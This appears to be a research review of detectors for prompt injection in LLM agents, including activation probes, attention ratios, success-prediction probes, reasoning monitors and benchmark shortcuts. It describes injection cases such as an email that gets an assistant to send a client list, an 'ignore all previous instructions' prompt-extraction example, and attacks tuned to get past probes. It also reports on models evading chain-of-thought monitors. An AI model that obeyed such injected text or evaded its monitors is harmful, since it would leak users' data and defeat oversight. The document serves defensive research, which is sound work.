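A compromised agent may also argue for the injected action. The assistant could write that the supplier needs the client list to schedule deliveries, so sending it helps the user. AlignmentCheck might accept this, since its prompt allows actions related to the request and gives the agent the benefit of the doubt. A monitor could judge only the call, but it would miss whatever the reasoning reveals. CausalArmor avoids the problem by deleting the reasoning that follows a flagged passage.

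An injection may imitate reasoning. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) evaluates these "thought injection" attacks on reasoning agents, and Ye and colleagues' work on role confusion suggests why they might succeed. A monitor that reads tool outputs could, like the agent, mistake the attacker's text for the agent's own conclusion. AlignmentCheck reads only what the agent wrote, so it is better protected unless the agent repeats the attacker's argument.

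### Newer models are harder to monitor

In March 2026 the outlook for reasoning monitors seemed good. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported tests of whether models could follow instructions about their own reasoning, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". A model that can't do this would presumably also struggle to hide a plan from a monitor. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, GPT-5.4 Thinking followed such instructions 0.3% of the time when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", noted that it had used the word and then used it four more times.

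GPT-6 Astra follows such instructions much more often than earlier models. Financial Express reports that, with reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed them 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and it can sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when asked to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that it has seen no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning.

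The tests concern misbehaviour by the model itself. OpenAI also found Astra significantly more robust to prompt injections than GPT-5.6 Sol, so fewer injections should succeed, but those that do may be harder to spot in the reasoning. The EchoLeak email contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email in its answer. An attacker could also instruct an agent not to mention an injection in its reasoning, and a model with more control over its reasoning would be better able to follow that instruction.

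Later evidence supports this. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model is better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at evading reasoning monitors in some tests. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examines how well models control their reasoning and how much they can do without writing any. Both are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but the researchers conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. They also found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can increase its control over its reasoning, although one form of it had greatly reduced that control in the March study.

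OpenAI monitors more than its own agents' reasoning. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that starts with activation probes. Other models then examine the reasoning and tool calls, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The tool calls may matter most for simple attacks, such as forwarding a client list, which takes only a couple of calls. Financial Express reports that Astra succeeded in some of OpenAI's simulated attacks without writing any reasoning.

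## Do the signals show that an attack is present or that it has worked?

When an agent acts without writing any reasoning, an operator with white-box access can still read its activations and attention. But most tests of these signals only compare inputs that contain an injection with inputs that don't, so a detector scores the same whether the attacks it flags worked or failed. Gupta and Tembey ran five methods on the same prompts and scored successful and failed attacks separately. Three methods were better at detecting the successful attacks, and two were better at detecting the failed ones.

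### Five methods on the same attacks

The test used two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma 4 26B, with 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts for each. Every prompt had a one-line system prompt, a user task and a block of outside content, so detectors could not identify attacks by their layout. The attacks put instructions in material such as support tickets, login records and code.

GPT-5.6 Luna judged each reply twice to decide whether the attack had worked. One judgement compared the reply with what the attacker had asked for. The other first considered whether the user's own task could explain the reply. Both times, the model had to quote the reply and state its confidence. A further pass decided the case if the judgements disagreed, if at least one was unclear or had a confidence below 0.8, or if the quotations failed a check. Of the 4,000 original cases, 645 needed this further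 pass. In the final sets, 800 attacks worked on Qwen and 569 on Gemma. Gupta and Tembey fixed every detector's scores before adding these labels and trained none of the detectors on them.

Most of the methods needed changes to run on these prompts. PIShield normally takes only the outside text as input, but here it took the whole prompt, including the user's task. The role probe measured Systemness instead of Userness, and the outside text was in a user message instead of tool output. The exposure probe from Dong and colleagues needs many labelled agent runs to train, so Gupta and Tembey trained it on AgentDojo and applied it to these single exchanges. Attention Tracker changed less, and its usual rule selected 19 attention heads on Qwen and 12 on Gemma.

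The table gives the AUROC for separating each group of attacks from the harmless prompts.

| Method | Qwen: successful | Qwen: failed | Qwen: all | Gemma: successful | Gemma: failed | Gemma: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.794 | 0.887 | 0.636 | 0.707 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.836 | 0.855 | 0.615 | 0.683 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.707 | 0.802 | 0.757 | 0.770 |
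| Jacobian lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.811 | 0.519 | 0.788 | 0.711 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.793 | 0.821 | 0.980 | 0.935 |

Each method favours the same group of attacks on both models. The 95% intervals extend at most 0.032 either side of these values, so the gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, although two are small (the role probe on Gemma and the exposure probe on Qwen).

An operator who compares detectors by their AUROC over all attacks can choose the wrong one. On Gemma, PIShield's AUROC over all attacks is much higher than Attention Tracker's, but Attention Tracker does better on the attacks that worked. The overall AUROC also depends on the share of attacks that succeed. If only 10% of the attacks on Qwen had worked, and the scores for successful and failed attacks had each stayed the same, PIShield's overall AUROC would have been 0.87 and Attention Tracker's 0.72. This matters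 for results on AgentDojo, where most attacks fail.

None of these AUROCs directly measures how well a score separates successful attacks from failed ones. If every harmless prompt scored 0.3, every failed attack 0.6 and every successful attack 0.7, both AUROCs would be 1, even though the score would also separate the two kinds of attack perfectly. The average scores give some indication of this separation. On Qwen, Attention Tracker averaged 0.808 for successful attacks and 0.475 for failed ones, while PIShield averaged 0.594 for successful attacks and 0.856 for failed ones.

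### Why an obvious attack might fail

Gupta and Tembey think PIShield and the Jacobian lens respond mainly to how clearly the model represents an injection as an attack. The model represents a blatant injection clearly, which raises the score and also makes the attack easier to refuse. A subtle injection may produce a weaker signal and still influence the response.

Two of their examples fit this account. In a failed attack on Qwen, meeting notes included an order to ignore all previous instructions, enter an unrestricted mode and reveal the system prompt. Qwen declined and offered to summarise the meeting. In a successful attack, a support ticket about travel expenses included an internal note asking for administrator web addresses and default account names instead of a normal summary. Qwen supplied them, along with some likely passwords. The note looks like something a support team might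 write.

The other three scores may more closely track the attack's influence on the response. A model has to use information from the injected text to obey it, and Attention Tracker measures part of that process. The role probe measures whether the text resembles a system prompt, which could give the text more authority. Ye and colleagues' experiments offer some support for this, since attacks that imitated the model's reasoning succeeded 9% of the time when their CoTness was lowest and 90% when it was highest. But Gupta and Tembey measured a different role.

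### What else could explain the difference?

The exposure probe does not fit this account. Like PIShield, it is a linear probe that reads activations just before the reply, and Dong and colleagues designed it to detect an injection whether or not the agent obeys it. On this account, it should detect failed attacks better than successful ones, as PIShield does, but it detects successful ones better. The two probes had different training data and read different layers, and either difference could matter more than whether a method measures recognition or influence.

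The successful and failed attacks also differ in ways unrelated to how the model processed them. Gupta and Tembey acknowledge that wording, length, source and attack type could all affect the scores. For example, several of the failed attacks they quote demand passwords or ways around safety filters. A model may refuse such requests because it was trained to refuse harmful content, even if it hasn't recognised an injection. If PIShield has also learned to respond to that kind of wording, it will score these attacks highly even if the model refused them only because they were harmful.

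Length could affect Attention Tracker in particular, since a longer document can draw more attention whatever the model does next.

The way the attacks were chosen may also have contributed. Originally, 747 attacks worked on Qwen and 335 on Gemma. Gupta and Tembey rewrote failed attacks by adding text that told the model to treat the embedded instruction as the controlling request. They replaced 53 failed attacks on Qwen and 234 on Gemma with rewritten versions that worked. About 41% of the successful Gemma attacks therefore contain an addition that the failed ones lack, and a detector might be responding to it. On Qwen the share is only about 7%, and the same three methods still favour successful attacks, so the rewriting can't account for the whole pattern.

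The Jacobian lens classifier uses the first 20 tokens of the reply, which often contain a refusal or a warning when an attack fails. Some of the lens's advantage on failed attacks may therefore come from the refusal itself, which would reveal little about what the model had detected beforehand.

A stronger test would use pairs of attacks with nearly identical wording, only one of which works. Gupta and Tembey recommend matched attacks for future work, along with experiments that intervene on the signals. Until someone runs these tests, the table is good evidence that performance on failed attacks doesn't predict performance on successful ones, but weaker evidence about why.

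### A separate probe for success

None of the five methods learned from examples of successful and failed attacks. In *BASIS*, Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained one probe to detect whether an injection was present and another to predict whether it would work. They wanted to avoid unnecessary refusals. If the assistant would have ignored the injected line in the supplier's email, blocking the email leaves the user without a summary and prevents no harm.

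Their defence, also called BASIS, computes a ratio for every attention head, using the attention from the last token of the input:

ratio = weight on the instruction / (weight on the instruction + weight on the data)

Attention Tracker's published code averages the same ratio over a few chosen heads. BASIS keeps the heads separate and gives each one a weight in each probe, and a penalty during training sets most of those weights to zero.

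The presence probe is trained on clean and attacked inputs, while the success probe is trained only on attacked inputs, each labeled by whether the model obeyed the attack. BASIS rejects an input only if both scores exceed their thresholds, and does so before the reply starts.

Qin and colleagues tested six open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on sentiment classification, translation, summarisation and questions about a passage. Every attack was an instruction to output a fixed phrase, such as "purple elephant dancing", and counted as successful if the output followed it. The presence probe had an AUROC of 1.000 on every model. Its score separated successful attacks from failed ones with an AUROC of only 0.707, while the success probe reached 0.953.

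The perfect score for detecting that an attack is present is probably due largely to the design of the attacks, which put the injected instruction after the data and ended with the same demand to output nothing else. Attention Tracker also scored 1.000 on these attacks, far above its results on AgentDojo. The gap between 0.707 and 0.953 is more informative because both scores come from comparing successful attacks directly with failed ones.

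The two probes also use largely different attention heads. On Qwen3-8B, the presence probe used about 10 heads per task, while the success probe typically used 100 to 300. For summarisation on Mistral Nemo, most of the presence probe's heads were in early layers, and the success probe's were mainly in middle and late layers. This fits the idea that the model processes the injected text in early layers and determines its response in later ones. The evidence is correlational, because Qin and colleagues didn't change the attention to see whether the outcome changed.

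The success probe could score well just by recognising the prompt template, which affects how much attention goes to the instruction. It learned from six templates together, and these varied greatly in strength. The weakest only stated the task, while the strongest repeated it after the data and told the model to ignore any instructions in the data. On Qwen3-8B's sentiment task, 178 of 500 attacks worked against the weakest template and none against the strongest.

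Results within a single template suggest that this is not the whole explanation. With the weakest template on that task, BASIS stopped 170 of the 178 attacks that would have worked and rejected 40 of the 322 that would have failed. Attention Tracker rejected every injection, including all 322 that would have failed. BASIS did worse on translation. With the strongest template on Qwen3-32B, it missed 50 of the 190 attacks that would have worked and rejected 119 of the 310 that would have failed.

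Using two probes instead of one made little difference, while the choice of label mattered much more. A single probe that treated both clean inputs and failed attacks as safe had an AUROC of 0.949 at predicting which attacks succeeded, almost the same as the separate success probe.

Qin and colleagues also average the success probe's predictions to estimate how well a prompt template resists attacks. Across 144 combinations of model, task and template, the estimate had a rank correlation of −0.99 with the actual attack success rate. But the probe was trained on attacks against the same combinations, so this doesn't show that it could rank templates that weren't in its training data.

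An attacker who knew the probe could weaken it. Qin and colleagues optimised 50 attacks on Qwen3-8B to achieve the attacker's aim while keeping the success probe's score low. Without a defence, 45 worked, and 12 (24%) still worked against BASIS. Only 0.6% of ordinary attacks on the same template both worked and got past BASIS.

### Success is harder to predict in an agent

An agent may read an injection several steps before acting on it, which makes the attack's success harder to label and predict. Dong and colleagues compared three labels on Qwen3-8B's AgentDojo runs, using the same data split and type of linear probe for each.

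| What the label records | AUROC on the held-out tests |
|---|---|
| The latest tool output contains an injection | 0.959 to 0.976 |
| An injection has appeared anywhere in the run so far | 0.874 to 0.932 |
| The attack eventually succeeds | 0.825 to 0.891 |

The activations at a given step are therefore a better sign of recent exposure to an attack than of whether it will succeed, partly because the outcome isn't settled yet. Jia and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B makes part of its decision while it reasons, so activations measured before the reasoning starts can't capture that part.

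The scores of 0.825 to 0.891 aren't directly comparable with BASIS's 0.953, because Qin and colleagues ranked only attacked inputs, whereas the AgentDojo data also include harmless steps. Since an attack can't succeed in a run without an injection, a success probe can get part of its score by detecting that an injection is present. Its AUROC could therefore overstate how well it separates successful attacks from failed ones.

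The AgentDojo results also limit how far Gupta and Tembey's account can apply. The exposure signal stayed almost perfect on the injections that Dong and colleagues rewrote until agents followed them, but it should have weakened if successful attacks were generally harder to detect. Qwen3-8B also often mentioned the risk in its reasoning but failed to resist the attack effectively. An attack can therefore succeed because the model doesn't detect it or because the model detects it and carries on anyway, and a drop in a presence score can reveal only the first case.

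### Choosing a signal for the job

A presence label suits someone who screens incoming mail, because it describes the text rather than what a particular assistant would do with it. The label remains correct if the company changes its model or system prompt, although the probe may need retraining. Failed attacks are also worth catching, because the same email might work on another employee's assistant. However, the operator should test the detector separately on successful attacks. On Qwen, PIShield scored 0.898 on failed attacks but 0.637 on successful ones, so an operator who saw only the first score would overestimate how well it detects attacks that work.

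To stop the assistant from sending the client list, an operator needs a signal that better indicates whether the attack has worked. A success probe can reduce needless refusals, but success depends on the model, the prompt and the task as well as the text. Qin and colleagues trained separate probes for each pairing of model and task, and an operator would probably have to retrain them after an update. Letting through an injection that the model is likely to ignore is also riskier in an agent than in BASIS's single exchanges, because the injected text stays in the agent's context and may affect a later step. The operator can also check the agent's proposed tool call with a method such as AttriGuard.

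In an investigation, the operator already knows whether the list went out and doesn't need a prediction, but a presence or recognition score can help explain the failure. If the exposure probe scored the email highly and the assistant still sent the list, the information was available and the operator could use it to trigger a warning, as Dong and colleagues do. If the score was low, the probe may need examples of similar emails. If the Jacobian lens showed no suspicious concepts, the email could still be an attack, since on Gemma the lens barely separated successful attacks from harmless prompts.

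## How reliable are the alarms in use?

A detector's score depends on both the attacks and the harmless cases in a test. Kale and Vishwanath examined the harmless cases in the usual test for exposure probes and found that a classifier could score almost as well as the probes without reading the model's activations or any of the text.

In that test, which follows the method of Dong and colleagues, the attacks and the harmless cases are steps from the same runs. If the assistant searches the mailbox, opens the supplier's email and then opens the client list, only the second step counts as an attack. But the injected line also makes the email longer, so if most runs look like this, a rule that flags long outputs at the second step will find most of the injections. Researchers call such a rule a shortcut because it separates the examples in a dataset without detecting the property they care about.

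To measure the shortcut, Kale and Vishwanath trained a classifier on seven numbers. Four describe position in the conversation: the step number, the number of messages and of tool outputs so far, and whether the latest message is a tool output. The other three are the lengths of the prompt, the latest tool output and all the tool outputs together. Across six open models, this classifier had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for the probes. With the position numbers alone, the AUROC was 0.80 to 0.86. The usual precaution of testing on new runs doesn't expose the problem, because the new runs have the same pattern.

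### The same step without the injection

A fairer test compares each attack with a harmless case at the same point in the same task. In one of the banking tasks, a user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The attacker has added a formatted block to the bill, signed with the user's name, that orders a different transfer. Kale and Vishwanath scored this step alongside four variations:

- the bill with no injection
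- the bill with the same signed block, which now says only that a planning review has moved to Friday
- the bill with a sentence asking people to bring a laptop to a workshop
- the bill with the attacker's order in plain words, without the block

A good probe should flag only the last of these. The table shows how often the probes flagged each one at the default threshold of 0.5, as medians over the six models. For "familiar applications", the probes were trained and tested on different tasks from the same applications. For "new applications", they were trained on two of AgentDojo's four applications and tested on the other two.

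| Test case | Familiar applications: standard probe, retrained probe | New applications: standard probe, retrained probe |
|---|---|---|
| No injection | 80%, 17% | 70%, 6% |
| Harmless notice in the attack's format | 98%, 11% | 94%, 10% |
| Harmless instruction to a person | 90%, 33% | 82%, 15% |
| Attack in plain words | 98%, 96% | 95%, 58% |

The standard probe flagged most of the harmless cases, but it didn't rely only on shortcuts. It still usually ranked real attacks above the same step without an injection, with a median AUROC of 0.87 in familiar applications. The classifier built on the seven numbers scored only 0.65 to 0.75 in that comparison.

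Kale and Vishwanath retrained the probe after adding the first two variations to its training data as harmless examples, which they call matched negatives. They also added the remaining steps of injection-free runs and, as attacks, the plainly worded orders. They did not train any probe on the harmless instructions to people. The retrained probe distinguished steps with an injection from the same steps without one with an AUROC of 0.98.

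Some of the improvement came from a new method for fitting the probe. With the new method and the old data, the probe flagged 59% of the injection-free steps in familiar applications, down from 80%. The new data accounts for the remaining drop to 17%.

The two kinds of matched example correct different shortcuts. In a separate comparison, adding only injection-free versions of the attacked steps reduced false alarms on those versions from 57% to 22%. Adding the same number of injection-free steps from other points in the conversation reduced them only to 45%. Adding only the harmless notices reduced false alarms on notices from 96% to 12%, but the probe still flagged 37% of the injection-free steps.

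The correction for formatting carries over only partly to other formats. All the harmless notices in training used the signed block. When Kale and Vishwanath put such notices after "TODO:" or a fake system message instead, the retrained probe flagged 49% of them in familiar applications. AgentDojo also uses the same attacker account throughout an application, so the probe may detect some injections in familiar applications by recognising an account number or email address.

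### A banner of gibberish

Shortcuts can be even harder to notice when an agent reads screenshots. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) trained a probe on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which processes images and text, while the model replayed recorded web tasks. In the attacked versions, a banner on the page contained an injected instruction. The probe separated attacked steps from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998.

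Li and colleagues then changed only the banner's contents, keeping its position, size, font and colour the same. Without retraining the probe, they tested how well it separated each new banner from clean pages and from the malicious banner.

| Contents of the new banner | New banner against clean pages | Malicious banner against new banner |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish of the same length | 0.998 | 0.489 |
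| A harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| A coloured rectangle with no text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe was as good at detecting gibberish as attacks and couldn't tell the two apart, so it was mostly detecting text in a banner. The result for harmless instructions leaves open the possibility that the text's meaning also contributed, but that test used only five different instructions.

The same study's test on text injections had a different flaw. A classifier using only four numbers reached an AUROC of 1.000, while the probe reached 0.705 on injections in the page's text and 0.771 on those in tool results. One of the four numbers was the difference in length between the prompt and its clean version, which is zero for every clean step and positive for every attack. That difference alone identifies every attack in the test, but an operator wouldn't have the clean version needed to calculate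 it, so the classifier couldn't be used as a detector in practice.

Li and colleagues tested only one 7-billion-parameter model, on 20 recorded tasks, and they call the study's wider relevance a conjecture. Kale and Vishwanath's results support that conjecture for text agents. Dong and colleagues' larger training sets narrowed the gap between familiar and unfamiliar cases. However, both kinds of case came from AgentDojo, where injections arrive at similar moments, so the narrower gap doesn't rule out a shortcut based on position.

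### Testing on a dataset the probe has never seen

Detectors can also learn to recognise which dataset an example came from. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Max Fomin of Zenity combined 18 public datasets, with about 105,000 examples in total. Six contained only attacks and five only harmless text. A probe trained on such a collection can do well by recognising text that resembles one of these datasets and giving it that dataset's label. Another classifier identified an example's dataset 89% of the time from the model's activations, and 97% of the time from features extracted by a sparse autoencoder.

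Fomin's test trains on all the datasets but one and tests on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset in turn. The table compares the resulting AUROC with the usual AUROC, for which examples from every dataset appear in both training and testing.

| Model | Usual test | Whole dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
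| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The four models differ considerably on unfamiliar data, although they score about equally well on the usual test. Failures on individual datasets can also be larger than the averages suggest. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a dataset of injections in tool outputs, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none of them. The Llama probe raised false alarms on 0.8% of emails from the energy company Enron when it had trained on other emails from the same source, and on 17.4% when it hadn't. An operator who relies on the lower figure could get the higher rate on their own mail.

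The datasets include jailbreaks and harmful requests as well as prompt injections, so the drop in AUROC isn't specific to injections. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, including giving some examples more weight and removing the directions that identify a dataset, but none closed the gap. Removing the 14 most suspect features from a sparse-autoencoder classifier changed its AUROC very little, so he doesn't claim that those features cause the gap.

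The held-out test can still improve the explanation that accompanies an alarm. A classifier's score is a sum over features, and each feature contributes its activity z multiplied by its weight w. Fomin also multiplies by r, the smallest fraction of the weight that remains when any one dataset is missing from training:

contribution = z × w × r

In an invented example, a feature for email formatting has an activity of 2 and a weight of 0.9, and a feature for orders addressed to an assistant has an activity of 1.5 and a weight of 0.8. Without r, they contribute 1.8 and 1.2, so an investigator would look at the formatting first. If r is 0.1 for formatting and 0.95 for orders, the contributions become 0.18 and 1.14. In a test, this correction changed the 20 highest-ranked features for 98% of 1,000 examples. Fomin hasn't tested whether people find the corrected explanations more useful.

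### New applications

In Kale and Vishwanath's tests, the retrained probe kept its false alarms low in applications it had never seen, but it flagged only 58% of the plainly worded attacks. It still tended to score those attacks higher than injection-free steps (AUROC 0.85, compared with 0.78 for the standard probe). All its scores were lower in new applications, so many attacks fell below the 0.5 threshold. A lower threshold would catch some of them.

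Lowering the threshold helps more on some models than on others. When Kale and Vishwanath set each threshold so that the probe flagged 5% of the injection-free steps, the retrained probe caught 96% of the formatted attacks on Qwen3-8B but only 31% on Qwen3.5-9B. The standard probe caught 78% and 23%, respectively. Training on three applications instead of two made little difference.

Many of the missed attacks would have done no harm, because the agent did not obey them. On Qwen3.5-9B, with a threshold set on the new application's own traffic, the agent obeyed 8% of the attacks that the retrained probe missed and 49% of those it caught. The pattern was similar for three other models, but on gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 4 31B the agent obeyed missed and caught attacks about equally often.

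### Attacks that give no orders

An attack doesn't have to contain an instruction. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests five text detectors on attacks against web-browsing agents, including misleading image captions and form fields designed to get an agent to enter the user's personal details. It groups the texts by whether two people agreed that they contained an explicit instruction.

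The detectors caught between 0% and 8% of attacks without explicit instructions. For each kind of attack with explicit instructions, the best detector usually caught between 40% and 100%. The exception was fake pop-ups, which the detectors almost never caught because other text surrounded the instructions. When Liu and colleagues rewrote a set of forum posts by hand to remove the instructions but keep the purpose, PromptArmor's detection rate dropped from 70% to 36%.

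The study didn't include activation probes, which might do better because they use more than the wording. But most of the probes in earlier tests were trained on examples with an inserted command, and two of them, PIShield and InstructDetector, are meant specifically to detect instructions. The only attacks that got past AttriGuard on Gemini 2.5 Flash also relied on a hint instead of an order. Until someone tests probes on hints, it seems reasonable to expect them to have some of the same weakness.

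Liu and colleagues chose harmless text of the same general types as their attacks, but *WAInjectBench* doesn't include versions of the same page with and without an injection. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) does, and it takes most of its injections from attacks observed in production, which should make it harder to score well through shortcuts.

### When attacks are rare

Even a detector without shortcuts can produce mostly false alarms, because most tool outputs are harmless. The share of alarms that are real depends on the detection rate d, the false alarm rate f, and the share r of tool outputs that contain an attack:

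real share = (r × d) / [r × d + (1 − r) × f]

A detector might catch 95% of attacks and flag 1% of harmless outputs. If 1% of a million tool outputs contain attacks, there are 10,000 attacks and 990,000 harmless outputs. The detector raises 9,500 true alarms and 9,900 false ones, so about half are real. If only 0.01% contain attacks, it raises 95 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. The AUROC is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on how common attacks are.

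For half the alarms to be real at the lower attack rate, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.0095%, or one in 10,500 harmless outputs. To be 95% confident that the true rate was that low, a tester would need about 32,000 independent harmless cases, even if none of them set off a false alarm. Many tests of injection detectors use far fewer. OpenAI's test of its guardrail on AgentDojo had only 97 harmless runs.

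Kale and Vishwanath assume an attack rate of 1%, which they say is close to an estimate for CVs but higher than estimates for web pages. Nobody seems to have a good estimate for business email, and a targeted company could receive far more attacks than an average one.

False alarms also add up over a task. If an agent reads 20 harmless tool outputs and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 18%. Liu and colleagues did a similar calculation for web pages. Their combined text detector flagged 2.5% of harmless posts and comments. Pages had an average of 6.7 of these, so the detector would flag about 15.5% of harmless pages.

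### A fast check before a slow one

An operator can tolerate more false alarms if each one leads to a second check instead of blocking the agent. A probe on the agent's own activations adds almost no computation, while a second language model that reads the conversation takes about a second per item. The second model would need 278 hours to check a million tool outputs. If it checked only the outputs flagged by the detector above, at an attack rate of 0.01%, it would check about 10,100 of them in 2.8 hours.

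If the second model confirmed 98% of the attacks it received and wrongly confirmed 2% of the harmless outputs, it would leave 93 true alarms and 200 false ones, so almost a third of the alarms would be real. These rates are invented, and they assume that the second model has no special trouble with the cases that fooled the probe. An ordinary note containing an instruction might well fool both. The second model also never receives the five attacks that the probe missed, so the system can't catch more attacks than the probe alone.

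The number of checks therefore depends mostly on the probe's threshold. Kale and Vishwanath estimated how many of every million tool outputs each probe would send for checking if 1% were attacks, and what share of the successful attacks it would flag. They tried the default threshold, one that flagged 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications, and one that flagged 1% of normal tool outputs in the new application where the probe would run. Neither of the last two requires examples of attacks from the new application.

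| Threshold | Application | Standard probe: checks, attacks flagged | Retrained probe: checks, attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default (0.5) | Familiar | 315,000, 100% | 74,000, 99% |
| Default (0.5) | New | 290,000, 100% | 41,000, 88% |
| Set on the training applications | Familiar | 20,000, 79% | 21,000, 95% |
| Set on the training applications | New | 60,000, 80% | 37,000, 82% |
| Set on the application's own traffic | Familiar | 18,000, 86% | 31,000, 94% |
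| Set on the application's own traffic | New | 23,000, 87% | 21,000, 74% |

At the default threshold, the standard probe sends almost a third of all tool outputs to the second model. The retrained probe sends far fewer, but its advantage depends on the threshold. In a new application, with a strict threshold set using that application's traffic, the standard probe flags more of the successful attacks than the retrained probe does, at a similar cost. Kale and Vishwanath explain that this threshold is above the scores of most injection-free steps, so the shortcut causes few false alarms. This suggests that an operator should collect normal traffic and adjust the threshold before spending much effort on retraining.

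A threshold chosen to flag 1% of normal outputs may flag a different share on other data. With the threshold set on the training applications, the retrained probe flagged from almost none to 11% of normal outputs, depending on the model. Normal outputs that contain instructions to people would raise that share further. Kale and Vishwanath project that if half the normal outputs in a new application contained such an instruction, the standard probe would send 202,000 checks per million at this threshold and the retrained probe would send 94,000.

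### Probes in production

Kale and Vishwanath say that Anthropic uses injection probes on tool outputs, citing its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, but they don't give detection or false alarm rates.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail about Google's probes, which detect users asking for help with cyberattacks. Google has deployed such probes in versions of Gemini that the public uses. The user is the attacker in these cases, so the detection rates don't apply to injections, but some of the engineering problems are the same.

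Google's design combines a probe with a language model. The probe decides alone when its score is very low or very high, and the language model judges the cases in between. When the probe passed about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide, so the saving is more certain than the improvement in accuracy. If an injection monitor let the probe decide alone on very high scores, it would again risk blocking harmless notices that look like attacks.

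Length is another problem. A simple probe can score every token and take the average:

average score = (1/n) × Σ (w · h)

Here n is the number of tokens, h is each token's activations, and w is the probe's weights. In an invented example, a 50-token message has 10 harmful tokens that score 6 and 40 others that score −1, so the average is 0.4 and a probe with a threshold of 0 would flag the message. If the same 10 tokens are in a 10,000-token document where the others also score −1, the average is −0.99 and the probe misses them. In Google's tests, this kind of probe missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of attacks inside very long prompts.

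Using the highest token score instead of the average prevents harmless text from diluting an attack's score, but a long document has more tokens that could score highly by chance. One probe that used the highest score caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. Kramár and colleagues selected a different version for further tests, which takes weighted averages over 10 neighbouring tokens and uses the highest average. It missed 3.0% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts, although its training data contained only shorter text. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much.

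Dong and colleagues' exposure probes read the activations at a single point just before the agent's turn, so they don't dilute the signal by averaging. But they work only if the model has carried the information forward from the injected line to that point. Operators whose tools return very long documents should test whether it does.

### Attackers who adapt

Ordinary test attacks can't show how a probe performs against someone trying to get past it. Dong and colleagues tried to make the test harder in two ways, on Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 31B. In the first, a language model repeatedly rewrote an injected tool output, and the researchers kept the versions that made the agent obey the injection. In the second, they added a fixed sentence to the injection telling the model not to represent any awareness of the attack in its activations.

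| Test | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Text rewritten until the agent obeyed | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Added sentence about the activations | 1.000 | 0.956 |

These AUROCs are very high, but they aren't evidence that the probes would withstand an attacker trying to evade them. The search in the first test selected text for how well it fooled the agent, without using the probe's score, so the attacks it found could still be easy for the probe to detect. The added sentence does target the probe, but Dong and colleagues didn't revise it when it failed.

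Kale and Vishwanath cite research on other activation monitors, which found that inputs optimised against a known monitor can reduce its detection rate. They don't test their own probe this way. The closest test on injections is probably the one on BASIS, where 24% of the attacks optimised against its success probe still worked.

Attackers can sometimes evade the monitor without knowing about it. Google's team had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite requests for help with cyberattacks as stories, and the selected probe missed 42% of them, compared with 9% of the original requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a monitor, missed 21% of the rewritten requests. Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Using a language model as a second stage doesn't fully solve the problem, because rewritten requests that get a low enough score from the probe never reach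 that model.

### Who can use each signal?

The signals differ in the access they require and in what they cost.

| Signal | Who can use it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Input-output attribution | Anyone who can run the agent again or score its actions with a separate open model | Up to about three times the agent's usual running time |
| Attention | Operators with white-box access | Extra memory, and labelled attacks from a similar agent |
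| Probes on activations | Operators with white-box access, or anyone who can run a small open model on the transcript | Almost no computation on the agent's own activations, but labelled training data |
| Readouts of internal concepts | Operators with white-box access | Training a translation tool, and about 500 generated tokens for each description in sentences |
| Written reasoning | Anyone whose provider supplies the reasoning text | About a second per action with a large monitor |

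Customers of closed models can apply a probe to a small open model that reads the transcript, as Dong and colleagues did and Fomin suggests. Zenity Labs' *Looking Inside* describes one such system, which feeds each conversation to Llama 3.1 8B and probes its activations. In Fomin's tests on unfamiliar datasets, this system caught 67% of indirect injections in emails, code and tables and 99% of those in tool results, but flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts. Zenity Labs considers that false alarm rate too high for the probe to be used alone. The choice of small model also matters, since the probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3.5 2B had such different results on InjecAgent.

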